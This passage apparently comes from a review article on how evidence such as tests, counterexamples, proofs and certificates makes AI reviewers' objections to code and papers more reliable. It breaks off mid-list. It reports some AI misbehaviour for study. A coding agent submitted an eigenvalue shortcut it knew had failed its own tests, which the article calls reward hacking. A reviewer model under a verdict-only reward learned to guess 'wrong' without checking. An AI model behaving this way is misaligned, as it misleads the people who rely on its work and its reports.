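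People who agree that a behaviour is wrong may still disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. curl used to wrongly accept a website's certificate if the site had a certain kind of malformed name. The team fixed the mistake in December 2025 and added tests for it, but did not call it a vulnerability because they thought an attack was too unlikely. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and MITRE sided with curl more than four months later. The tests could not settle the dispute, because it was about how likely an attack was.

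A much larger set of reports showed the same difficulty. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 reports with reproducers. curl's maintainers agreed that five described vulnerabilities. Another 36 described ordinary bugs, three described no bug at all, and one was completely wrong. That report reversed the correct and incorrect behaviour, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

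The scanner's precision is therefore 91% if any real bug counts as a correct objection, but 11% if the report must be right about the vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but excessively long and much too quick to claim a vulnerability. The reports often described combinations of settings that real users are unlikely to choose, and curl had recently raised its threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability.

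### What else differed between the reports

The table compares the reports that curl and Mozilla received.

| Reports | Number | Vulnerabilities | Other real bugs | Reproducing case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl, 2024 | 86 | almost 13% | not reported | share unknown |
| curl, January to November 2025 | 140 | below 6% | not reported | share unknown |
| curl, ordinary reports in 2026 | not reported | 15–16% in April | about 43% | often |
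| curl, Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | no, checked by reading the code |
| curl, OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | yes |
| Firefox, Anthropic's reports, early 2026 | 112 | 22 (20%) | 90 (80%) | yes |

Reports with reproducers seem much more likely to describe a real bug, but the curl and Mozilla reports differed in other ways too. Many of curl's reporters in 2025 were strangers hoping for a reward, while Anthropic's researchers worked directly with Mozilla and their employer had an interest in showing what its models could do. The researchers also used newer models than curl's reporters had in 2025. The two projects' vulnerability figures are not directly comparable, because curl dismisses flaws it considers too unlikely to cause harm, whereas Mozilla assumes certain memory errors are exploitable.

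The improvement at curl is just as hard to trace to one cause. Within a few months, the project stopped paying rewards and changed its reporting platform twice, while the models improved. Stenberg does not say how many reports had reproducers before and after. Mozilla credits its own progress to more capable models and better ways of using them, including running tests.

Two scans of curl with Anthropic's technology are more closely comparable, though they don't isolate the effect of reproducers. In May 2026, someone with access to Claude Mythos used it to analyse curl's code. The model checked its findings by rereading the code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, Stenberg and his colleagues accepted one as a vulnerability and another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, so two of the five reports described a real bug, compared with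 41 of the 45 from the OSS Scanner.

Reproducers might not have prevented those three errors. The errors concerned limitations that curl's documentation already described, so a script would have shown the reported behaviour. The May scan also listed about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. A capable model can therefore report ordinary bugs quite reliably just by reading the code.

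## Generated tests as evidence for a weaker reviewer

The curl and Mozilla reports cannot isolate the effect of evidence, but Guo and colleagues kept the reviewer the same and changed only its evidence. Their reviewers were language models older or smaller than the main coding agent whose work they judged. Each reviewer decided whether the agent's patch, a proposed code change, solved the problem described in an issue (a bug report or request), and could accept the patch, reject it or abstain.

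### One reviewer, three kinds of evidence

The study uses 411 traces, the records coding agents leave of their work. These include the patch, the commands the agent ran and often a closing summary. The agents were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. Their tasks came from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real issues in open-source projects. Each task has official tests that the agent never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others already pass and should keep passing. Guo and colleagues ran these tests on every patch and counted a patch as sound if it passed them all.

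Only 213 of the traces can be used to measure how well a reviewer separates defective patches from sound ones. In the other 198, the agent submitted either a correct patch (61) or no code change (137). The main set has 154 traces from GPT-5.4, of which 101 failed the official tests. Among those failures, 76 left out something the issue required, 9 broke something that used to work, and 16 changed no code.

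The six reviewers were Llama 3.1 8B, three Qwen models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. Each judged a trace five times, and the majority decided. They received three kinds of evidence:

- **The agent's own account:** the patch, the closing summary or the full trace.
- **Organised notes:** a list of the changed code, the issue's requirements and possible omissions, which nobody had checked.
- **Independent checks:** the results of tests or code analysis that the review system had run itself.

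### The integer that passes for a boolean

One trace shows how each kind of evidence affected a reviewer. Django, a Python web framework, has a database filter called `__isnull` that should be given only `True` or `False`. Django's bug tracker has a ticket, *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, to raise an error for any other value. GPT-5.4 added a guard that raises an error when the value is `not in (True, False)`. The guard looks correct but still accepts the integer 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`.

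Given only the Django patch, Llama 3.1 8B accepted it in all five votes. Given the organised notes as well, it rejected the patch in all five. The notes included the point that this kind of comparison can behave unexpectedly for 0 and 1, but also a warning that the patch edited test files. Such warnings appear for good patches too, and with notes of this kind the model rejected 40 of the 53 sound patches in the main set. With official test results, it rejected the Django patch, which had failed a test, in all five votes and rejected none of the 53 sound patches.

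The agent had already written a test that could expose its mistake. The test checks that passing the integer 1 causes an error, so it would have failed. But the agent never managed to run it, and finished anyway.

Failing the official test may not show that a patch lets 1 through. A Django maintainer first proposed a guard that would have raised an error for 1, then decided to start with a deprecation warning because many people probably used 1 and 0. The test in Debian's copy of Django 3.2 checks for that warning. If the benchmark uses the same version of the test, it would also fail a patch that correctly raised an error for 1, as requested in the ticket.

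### Notes that raise both rates

Reviewers that saw only a patch rarely objected to it. On the 32 traces that Guo and colleagues used to design their system, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defective patches from the patch alone and rejected almost no sound ones. With organised notes, it caught 91% but also rejected 86% of the sound patches. Even with the full trace, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B caught only 17% of omissions.

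The reviewers could use a correct hint. Guo and colleagues took 15 correct patches and deleted one branch of the logic from each, leaving code that still ran. With ordinary notes, four models each caught between 1 and 8 of the omissions. When the notes named the missing piece, all four caught all 15. Adding the same heading with nothing under it did not have this effect. But the researchers knew what they had deleted, whereas a system reviewing real patches has to guess what is missing.

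The table shows the results on the 122 GPT-5.4 traces outside the design set, of which 90 were defective and 32 sound.

| Reviewer | Recall with notes | Over-rejection with notes | Recall with official results | Over-rejection with official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
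| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With notes, no reviewer's recall was more than ten percentage points above its over-rejection rate, so a rejection was weak evidence that a patch was defective. Larger models were not consistently better, and Qwen3 235B caught the fewest defects.

One correct patch to a PHP tool shows why the notes helped so little. They listed as concerns that the patch edited tests, that its code contained words from the issue such as "array" and "echo", and that nothing proved the problem was fixed. These points were all true, but none indicated a defect. On the 61 correct patches in the other sets, three reviewers with notes accepted only 5 to 12 each, and GPT-4.1 abstained on 40.

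Official test results improved both rates for five of the six reviewers, and GPT-4.1 judged all 122 traces correctly. Guo and colleagues call this an upper bound because a reviewer of new code does not normally have official tests. The same test results also determined which patches counted as sound, so GPT-4.1's perfect score shows that it can act on a clear result but does not show whether it can find a bug itself.

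### Models that misread a clear result

Qwen 2.5 72B was the exception. Official results raised its recall from 43% to 91%, but its over-rejection also rose, from 44% to 47%. Guo and colleagues ran it again on the main set without the unchecked warnings, and it rejected 41 of the 53 sound patches. Of the 198 false rejections they examined, 173 contradicted their own cited evidence. In one, the model wrote that the official tests had failed but quoted two lines showing that they had passed. It had relied on the agent's own failed attempts to run tests. When explicitly instructed to treat the official results as decisive, it still rejected 40 of the 53.

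Llama 3.1 8B made the same kind of mistake less often. It rejected the correct PHP patch in all five votes, apparently because the issue described the old bug at length. In one vote, it changed "passed" to "failed" in the line it quoted. It misread the results this way for 10 of the 61 correct patches in the other sets, while GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 never did. The reverse error was rare; Llama and GPT-OSS-120B each accepted one of the 137 submissions that contained no code changes.

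Models can misread even a clear result, so Guo and colleagues recommend that a program apply a decisive check directly, for instance by rejecting a patch when a reliable test fails.

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) compares program checks with language-model judgements on claims in research papers. The team's library, ARATest, turns a claim such as "method A beats method B on these four datasets" into a fixed comparison of table entries. It found all 553 errors planted in tables and raised no false alarms on 19 valid tables. A language model with the same evidence found 342 of the errors, and one that also had a calculator found 319. Both took nine to ten times longer per check. The comparison favours the program, because the same team designed the checks and planted the errors. The program also needs each claim translated into a precise rule, and the team managed this,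 with evidence attached, for only 54 of 243 claims.

### A procedure without official tests

To see how much of the upper bound a usable system could recover, Guo and colleagues built a procedure that tries the cheapest checks first and stops at the first decision:

1. If the agent changed no code, the program rejects the submission.
2. The program analyses the code without running it and rejects the patch if it introduced an error, such as a name that the code uses but never defines.
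3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the issue and the patch and writes a test, with up to three attempts. The program runs the test on the unpatched code and discards it unless it fails because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the patched code, accepting the patch if the test passes and rejecting it if the test fails.
4. If nothing has settled the case, Llama 3.1 8B reviews it in five votes and may abstain.

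The second stage counts only errors that the patch caused. Without this restriction, it would have rejected two correct patches in the design set for problems that existed before the patch.

The fail-first rule in the third stage reverses Meta's requirement that a test pass on the old code, because here the patch is supposed to add or repair something. If a test already passes without the patch, passing again afterwards is no evidence that the patch worked. Failures caused by a faulty setup don't satisfy the rule.

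One of the generated tests checks the permissions of files that users upload to a Django site. It requires the permissions to be 644, which lets other accounts on the computer read the file. The unpatched code set them to 600, which blocks those accounts, so the test failed for the right reason. The test passed on the patched code, and the program correctly accepted the patch.

According to *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), the 2024 benchmark *SWT-Bench* defined a stricter version of the rule, in which a test must fail on the buggy code and pass on the developers' fix. Filtering patches with such tests substantially raised precision. But a reviewer of a new patch has no developer fix to run the test on, and can check only that the test fails on the buggy code.

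Because the generator sees the patch, it could write a test that merely repeats what the patch does. Guo and colleagues found no test that passed on the agent's patch but failed on the developers' fix, and tests generated without access to the patch did worse. Faulty tests were a bigger problem. When the researchers reran 18 failed tests in a more faithful software environment, none produced a usable decision.

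### Where the false rejections came from

On 121 of the held-out traces, the procedure had a recall of 76% and an over-rejection rate of 66%. It decided 89% of the cases and got 33% of those wrong. On the 59 Gemini traces, recall was 80% and the over-rejection rate was 67%. The table breaks down the 121 decisions, with counts calculated from the published rates and totals.

| Decided by | Defective, rejected | Defective, accepted | Sound, rejected | Sound, accepted | Abstained |
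|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-patch and static checks | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated test | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 13 |
| Total | 68 | 15 | 21 | 4 | 13 |

Of the 89 rejections, 68 were correct, a precision of 76%. But 74% of the patches were defective, so rejecting every patch would have been almost as precise. The procedure accepted only 4 of the 32 sound patches.

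Llama made 19 of the 21 false rejections, all on patches that the checks had failed to settle. It rejected 44 of the 58 defective patches that reached it (76%) and 19 of the 27 sound ones (70%), so its verdict hardly depended on whether the patch worked. Llama also over-rejected the most of the six reviewers with organised notes, so another model in the last stage might have done better.

If a team kept only the automatic rejections and gave the other 95 patches to a person, it would automatically reject 24 defective patches and 2 sound ones. Over-rejection would fall to 6%, but recall would also fall, to 27%. Almost all of the 15 defects caught before the test stage were submissions with no code changes, which a person would spot at once. Guo and colleagues did not measure how much reviewing time their procedure would save.

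They also let GPT-4.1 read files and run code itself on 60 of the traces. When it reached a decision, it was wrong less often than the procedure (36% against 46% on the GPT-5.4 traces and 11% against 33% on the Gemini traces). But it decided only about half the cases and read 58 to 84 times as much text. It ran fewer than one command per trace on average, so these results provide little evidence about reviewers that run a lot of code.

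### What a failing or passing test is worth

The patch was wrong in 9 of the 11 cases (82%) where a generated test failed, but correct in only 3 of the 10 cases (30%) where the test passed. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failed test can support rejecting a patch, but a single passing test cannot establish that the patch is correct.

The difference arises because a single failure proves a defect if the test checks only what the issue requires, while a pass covers only the behaviour that the test exercises. In one Django case, the generated test checked part of the required behaviour and passed, but the official tests showed that another part was still wrong. A failure does not prove a defect if the test requires more than the issue does. Another generated test failed on both the agent's patch and the developers' fix. It had satisfied the fail-first rule, since a test that requires too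 much will usually fail on the old code too.

Much of the measured gap also comes from the share of defective patches. Of the 21 patches that a generated test decided, 16 were defective (76%), so rejecting every patch without a test would have been right 76% of the time, and accepting every patch 24%. Rejecting only the patches that failed their test would have been right 82% of the time, and accepting only those that passed 30%. The tests failed on 9 of the 16 defective patches and 2 of the 5 sound ones. With the same failure rates and equal numbers of defective and sound patches, failing and passing tests would each have been right about 58% of the time. Twenty-one patches are too few to establish how large the real difference is.

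Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide much more data in *SWEPatchTest*. They had coding agents write test suites for 619 issues and ran each suite on many patches for the same issue, 82,579 patches in total. GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's suites were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the incorrect patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones. The table converts GPT-5.6-sol's rates into the chance that a result is right, counting runs with no clear outcome as errors.

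| Tests | Share of patches that are defective | Failing test is right | Passing test is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 76% | 82% | 30% |
| Guo and colleagues, rescaled | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol | 76% | 85% | 58% |
| Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol | 50% | 64% | 81% |

When defective and sound patches are equally common, a pass from GPT-5.6-sol's tests is more trustworthy than a failure. A suite checks more requirements than a single test, so a defective patch is less likely to pass, but a sound patch is more likely to fail on a requirement that isn't in the issue. Lu and colleagues also included the suites that broke the fail-first rule in their averages, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

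Even the stricter rule from *SWT-Bench* does not guarantee a good test. One suite for the web server Caddy failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix, but it rejected a correct patch because it required an error for an empty setting, which the issue had not mentioned. It also accepted an incorrect patch because it did not check the order of network addresses, which the official tests check but the issue did not mention. GPT-5.6-sol's suites met the stricter rule on 59% of the tasks, but they both met it and judged every patch correctly on only 9%.

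The official tests behind these figures are sometimes wrong too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. In 35.5% of them, the tests required particular implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not mention. Many of Guo and colleagues' traces come from the same benchmark, so some of their "defective" patches may be sound, and some of the rejections they count as correct may be false objections. Lu and colleagues screened out tasks with unsuitable tests, but more than half of the tasks they kept come from SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of all tasks in that benchmark are broken.

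Official tests can also be too lenient. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI auditor wrote new tests for patches that had passed every official test in SWE-bench Verified. A new test counted only if it failed on the agent's patch and passed on the developers' fix. Of the patches, 26.8% failed at least one such test. Some of these may differ from the developers' fix only in ways the issue allows, but others were probably defective.

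## Counterexamples, proofs and replayable certificates

A team can go further than asking for a test and accept an objection only if the evidence proves it, for instance an input on which a program gives a provably wrong answer. This rule should let through very few false objections, but it may also exclude real flaws that a reviewer notices but can't prove.

### What counts as a counterexample

Programming contests are a good place to measure this cost, because each problem comes with a precise specification and a reference solution. Let X be the set of legal inputs to a problem, and let R(x, y) be true if y is an acceptable output for the input x. An input x is a counterexample to a program s if

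x ∈ X and R(x, s(x)) is false.

A program called a validator checks whether the input is legal. The judging system then compares the tested program's output with the reference solution's, or runs a checker if several answers are acceptable. Crashing or exceeding the time limit also counts as an unacceptable output.

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both conditions matter. A contest problem required an array whose parts had certain minimums and maximums. One program used 0 to mean that no minimum had been set, but 0 was also a legal minimum. Given an input that required a single number with a minimum of 0, the program answered that no solution exists, although 0 is a valid solution. If the rules had allowed only positive minimums, the input would have been illegal and the objection to the program false. The program had passed all the official tests,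 so a benchmark that relied on them would have counted this correct objection as false.

### From under 10% to most wrong programs

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong solutions to contest problems, by asking them to write a program that prints a counterexample. A few lines of code can print an input far too long for the model to write out itself. The best models succeeded on fewer than 10% of the cases, although Sinha and colleagues estimated from the models' contest ratings that they could solve up to 48.7% of the problems. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) cites 48.7% as a solution rate, but it is only an estimate, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a team that used one of these models in early 2025 and required a counterexample for every rejection would have let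 more than 90% of these wrong programs through.

Success rates are now much higher. The system in *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) broke 64.8% of its target programs with DeepSeek V3.2 and 51.4% with GPT-5-Mini. DeepSeek's rate fell to 23.8% with its reasoning mode switched off. These figures are not directly comparable with REFUTE's, because CodeHacker attacked wrong programs that had passed a weaker set of tests, could revise a failed attempt several times, and had separate generators for very large inputs and for programs that rely on hashing.

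A closer comparison uses programs from UOJ-Bench, which Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Problem Solving*. Its hard set contains 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests before another contestant found a counterexample. REFUTE also consists of programs for which people had already found counterexamples. Deng and colleagues gave several models one attempt at each program, without tools. GPT-5.5 judged 89.9% of the programs wrong and found counterexamples for 77.0%. Qwen3.6-35B, a much smaller model, judged almost as many wrong (87.6%) but found counterexamples for only 10.9%. Every program in the set is wrong, so the percentage judged wrong does not penalise models that also reject correct programs.

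### What the rule costs strong and weak reviewers

Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad so that the test would include sound programs. Its harder part has 210 accepted and 420 rejected programs, written by people and by language models. The reviewer sees only the problem and one program. It returns a verdict, a diagnosis and, if it suspects a fault, a generator for a counterexample. The judging system checks the counterexample with a validator and a reference solution that the reviewer never sees.

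| Reviewer | Sound programs it did not accept | Wrong programs it tried to break | Wrong programs it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 96% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32% | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 82% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 75% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-35B with tools | 39% | 70% | 46% |
| Arbiter (Qwen3.6-35B with tools and further training) | 33% | 92% | 79% |

The first column is calculated from the share of sound programs each reviewer accepted. If a team ignored every objection without a confirmed counterexample, that column would drop to roughly zero for all six reviewers, because no legal input can break a correct program. Recall would fall from the value in the third column to the value in the fourth, a loss of about four percentage points for GPT-5.5 and about 66 for Qwen3.6-35B without tools. The rule would therefore reduce a weak reviewer's recall far more than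 a strong one's, even though the weak reviewer makes more of the false objections that the rule is meant to stop.

These figures are close to a best case, because a team reviewing new software seldom has a reference solution to confirm the counterexamples.

Arbiter's training shows that a reviewer may learn to guess if its reward doesn't depend on evidence. Deng and colleagues first rewarded the model only for correct verdicts. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, it could earn most of the reward by always guessing "wrong". Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%. In the final version, a correct rejection earned 0.05 points without evidence and up to 1.00 with an input that broke the program. Across both benchmarks, the trained model found such inputs for 62.7% of the wrong programs, compared with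 40.6% before training.

A confirmed counterexample proves that the program is wrong, but the reviewer's explanation may still be mistaken. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses against the code and the official results. Among diagnoses that came with a counterexample, the input broke the program for 71.6% of the correct ones and 10.3% of the incorrect or empty ones. Rejecting every diagnosis in this group whose input didn't break the program would therefore have discarded more than a quarter of the correct ones and kept about a tenth of the others.

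The discarded prose can help with repairs. In another experiment, Deng and colleagues gave Arbiter's feedback to a second model and asked it to repair the program. The second model scored higher with the verdict and the diagnosis than with the verdict and the counterexample in ten of twelve comparisons, and adding the counterexample to the diagnosis did not consistently help. A counterexample is more useful for deciding whether to believe an objection than for fixing the fault. Of the 163 correct diagnoses that identified a bug in a rejected program, 82% pointed to its cause in the code and 54% also described the correct behaviour.

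### Proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement means what the author intended. This limitation matters more now that language models translate large numbers of theorems into Lean. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps people review such statements.

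The equation n − m + m = n holds for all natural numbers n and m with m ≤ n. A reviewer who wonders whether the condition m ≤ n is needed can ask ProofPatch to remove it. The tool reruns the original proof, tries nine automatic provers and searches for a counterexample. It finds n = 0 and m = 1. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1 rather than 0. The check took 0.4 seconds and showed that the condition is necessary.

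ProofPatch can run three checks on any statement without help from the reviewer. It looks for a counterexample to the statement as written. It tests whether the assumptions contradict each other, which would make the theorem vacuously true. It also removes each assumption in turn to see whether the theorem still holds.

Che and colleagues ran these checks on 1,527 statements that annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the informal original. Language models had translated most of them from textbook exercises. For comparison, the language model Qwen3.5-122B judged each statement by reading it alongside the original. Strict evidence means a counterexample or contradictory assumptions, and broad evidence also includes an unnecessary assumption. Some figures in the table are calculated from the published rates and counts.

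| Source of the objection | Objections | Correct | Precision | Recall | Faithful statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict evidence | 47 | 45 | 96% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Broad evidence | 85 | 75 | 88% | 8% | 1.7% |
| Model's verdict | 906 | 792 | 87% | 87% | 20% |

Objections based on broad evidence were hardly more precise than the model's, and their recall was less than a tenth as high. On the textbook exercises alone, 93% of them were correct, compared with 90.5% of the model's. Eight of the ten false objections based on broad evidence concerned an unnecessary assumption in an otherwise faithful statement. Lean had established that the assumption was unnecessary, but the informal theorem may have contained it too. The organised notes in the study by Guo and colleagues also listed true facts that did not indicate a defect.

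Strict evidence is more reliable than it appears in the table. Its two objections counted as false concern the same exercise, which the formal versions state for all natural numbers. Both versions are false for n = 0, and a reference translation excludes that case, so the annotator may have been wrong to call them faithful.

Strict evidence has a clearer advantage when fewer statements are unfaithful. In this test, about 61% were unfaithful. If only 10% were and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 62% with strict evidence, 35% with broad evidence and 33% for the model's verdicts.

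The 149 graduate-level statements were harder for the model. It gave a usable verdict on 143 and objected to 78 of them, and 40 of those objections (51%) were correct. Broad evidence produced eight objections, seven of them correct. With so few objections, the 95% confidence interval for that precision runs from about 53% to 98%. All these comparisons use a single judge, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes on graduate-level mathematics.

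Recall is low because most unfaithful statements are true and consistent but differ in meaning from the original. For example, a model might translate "there are infinitely many primes" as "there is a prime greater than 100". The translation has no counterexample and no contradictory or unnecessary assumptions, so it passes all three checks. Only someone who compares it with the original sentence can see the problem. A better search for counterexamples would not help with such statements. It did help with wrong programs, because there the reviewer compares the program's output with the specification.

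Che and colleagues also added the evidence to the model's prompt. This did not improve accuracy (84.5% before and 84.0% after), mainly because the model already objected to most of the statements that the checks had caught. The model agreed with the strict evidence in 40 of 47 cases. Of the other seven, the annotators' label supported the evidence in five, and two were the disputed versions for n = 0. Letting strict evidence overrule the model raised accuracy to 84.7%. The gain is tiny, but it supports Guo and colleagues' recommendation to apply decisive checks directly.

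### Checks that are too weak or too strict

Even strict evidence is unreliable if the program that checks it is wrong, so CodeHacker tests its own validator and checker before it attacks other code. A language model looks for illegal inputs that the validator accepts and unusual legal inputs that it rejects. It also tests the checker with plausible wrong answers and with correct answers that differ from the reference solution's. Whenever an attack succeeds, the system repairs the tool. Shi and colleagues had people step in for fewer than 5% of cases, for example when checking an answer was itself a difficult algorithmic problem.

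On 1,000 problems that allow several correct answers, improving the checker raised the share of correct programs that the benchmark's existing tests accepted from 95.5% to 96.6%, and the share of wrong programs that they rejected from 82.1% to 84.0%. Improving the validator had slightly lowered the share of wrong programs rejected, because some of them had failed only on illegal inputs, which are not valid evidence against a program.

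Adding CodeHacker's counterexamples to the tests then raised that share from 84.0% to 96.1%, while the share of correct programs accepted fell by 0.2 percentage points. Shi and colleagues attribute this drop to hidden bugs in programs that the contest had accepted. Such a large gain for a small loss may not carry over to reviews of new code, because a test suite can keep every useful counterexample that anyone finds for a problem, while a reviewer has to find one for the program at hand.

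Outside contests, there is often no specification precise enough for a validator. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, have language models work out from the task what to check. Their system reviews the finished work of a coding agent and produces a certificate, a record of what it checked and what it found:

1. One model turns the agent's work into a list of claims and notes which claims depend on others. The last claim is that the delivered result solves the task.
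2. Another model lists the conditions that must hold for each claim to be true. For the last claim, it sees the task but not the agent's work, so the agent cannot lower the standard to something like "the supplied tests pass".
3. A critic attacks the list from both sides. It describes a situation in which every condition holds but the claim is false, which means the conditions are too weak, or one in which the claim is true but a condition fails, which means they are too strict. The system repairs the list, and if an objection still stands after the last round, the claim remains unverified.
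4. For each condition, one model proposes a check, a second runs it, and a third examines whether the result really answers the question.
5. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict. No language model can award a pass.

A check that crashes, times out or returns unreadable output never counts as a pass. It doesn't count as a refutation either, because the system rejects work only on conclusive evidence that a required condition fails. Between these outcomes, the system can abstain with verdicts such as "unverified". Passing a check of the agent's log alone isn't enough to verify the result, because the log may describe something that isn't in the delivered files.

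This certificate gives a weaker guarantee than the witnesses returned by certifying algorithms. A small program can completely check a witness such as a drawing of a graph, but here language models choose the conditions and judge the evidence. Someone who replays a saved check can confirm its result but must still judge whether it was the right check.

### How the certificates performed

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For each of 89 tasks, they asked the system to pick the best of five recorded attempts by an agent. The choice matters only for the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed the official tests and others had failed. The system received credit for 30 of these. When the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, instead scored the attempts by reading the recordings, it received credit for 24. With a different model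 and a finer way of scoring, that method reportedly reached about 28, so the system's advantage over the best known result is only about two tasks.

The way Sun and colleagues credited ties may account for some of the difference. The certificates use five verdicts, from "verified" down to "refuted", so several attempts can easily tie for first place. A task counted as solved if any of the top-ranked attempts had passed the official tests. If the system ranks three attempts equal first and only one is correct, it receives full credit, though picking one of the three at random would have only a one-in-three chance of success. A system that ranked all five attempts equal on every task would score 36 out of 36.

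The competing method gives numerical scores, so it probably benefits less from this rule. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the 30 tasks involved a tie. If 12 tasks had ended in a tie between one correct and one incorrect attempt, random choice would lower the expected score to 24, the same as the baseline with the same model. The number of ties also depends on the tie-breaker, which the paper describes in two ways. In the main text, it is the number of optional requirements an attempt violates, and in an appendix, it is the share of the task's conditions that the system verified.

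The six missed tasks show how the checks themselves went wrong:

- In two tasks, the system verified a failed attempt because it had checked the result against something the agent itself had produced. For one of these, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and the checks used the agent's own repaired copy as the standard.
- In two tasks, it refuted the only correct attempt by reading a requirement too literally. One task named three software libraries, and the system rejected a program for also importing `sys`, a standard part of Python.
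- In two tasks, it could not run the decisive checks. One of them needed an image-recognition model that did not work in the test environment.

Only the last pair resulted from the rule that a failed check never counts as a pass. In the others, the conditions were too weak or too strict, which the critic was supposed to catch. On selected tasks, Sun and colleagues replaced the model in every role with gpt-5.6-terra. It corrected some errors in finding and judging evidence, but it also accepted the circular database check and rejected the program that imported `sys`.

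Strict checking also exposed a flaw that the official tests missed. One task required a function that finds a small matrix's largest eigenvalue and the corresponding eigenvector, faster than a standard library and accurately enough to pass a specified equality test. An agent used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one that the standard library handled correctly but on which the shortcut failed because of rounding. The official tests checked only one random matrix of each size.

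Sun and colleagues call the shortcut reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the tests without doing what the task required. The agent had seen a similar failure in its own testing and submitted the function anyway. The counterexample, which contains numbers as large as 5 × 10²³ next to numbers below 1, shows that the function breaks the stated rule. But someone still has to decide whether that matters in practice, as curl's maintainers did with reports about unlikely combinations of settings.

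Producing a certificate took tens of minutes per attempt, while the agent needed about three minutes to do the work. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether certificates save people time.

The extra computation can improve the work itself. When an agent received refutations and counterexamples while still working, it solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without them, and 11 of 12 difficult mathematics problems, compared with 8. But it ran about ten times as long, and the system sent it back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without a certificate, so some of the gain may have come from the additional time. The agent also failed six Terminal-Bench tasks that it had solved without the verifier, and one run per task is too few to tell whether mistaken refutations or chance caused these losses.

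### When saved evidence goes out of date

A certificate applies to the version of the work that the reviewer examined. Suppose a reviewer approves a theorem that a function called `clamp` never returns a value above a given limit. If someone later rewrites `clamp`, the theorem's text stays the same and its proof may still work, but the theorem is now about a different function.

ProofPatch stores each decision with a fingerprint of the formal statement and every project definition it depends on. If any of these changes and Lean cannot recognise the new version as equivalent, the decision goes back to the reviewer. Che and colleagues simulated 12,898 such decisions on 229 real changes to Lean's mathematics library. The tool sent back 118, including 78 where the theorem's text had not changed. Comparing only the theorems' text would have missed those 78 and sent back 54 others unnecessarily.

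ProofPatch requires another review when it cannot confirm that a theorem still means the same thing. In 26 of the 118 decisions, the theorem still stated the same facts because the new definition was provably equivalent to the old one, but Lean's quick comparison could not confirm this. The reviewer has to look at these theorems again, though the stored counterexamples and proofs can be rerun without repeating the original search.

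## Rerunning a paper's experiments with FactReview

Most claims in research papers lack a precise specification or a formal statement, so a reviewer can rarely refute them with a counterexample. But if a claim rests on an experiment and the code is available, the reviewer can try to rerun the experiment. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines such reruns with other checks. The system judges a paper claim by claim and does not recommend whether to accept or reject it.

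### From a claim to a status

FactReview works in six steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims that matter for the paper's contribution or findings. It records each claim's text, its location in the paper and the conditions under which it is supposed to hold. If two parts of a sentence need different evidence, they become two claims.
2. Four kinds of check gather evidence. They search the literature, go through the theory, ask whether the design of the experiments supports the conclusion, and inspect the code and run it where possible.
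3. Before a run, the system writes an execution plan with the command, the expected output and the conditions that must match the paper. The plan also explains how each possible outcome would affect the judgement.
4. If the run fails, the system can attempt up to three rounds of repairs. A repair must leave the scientific method and the evaluation target unchanged, and the system records it before trying again.
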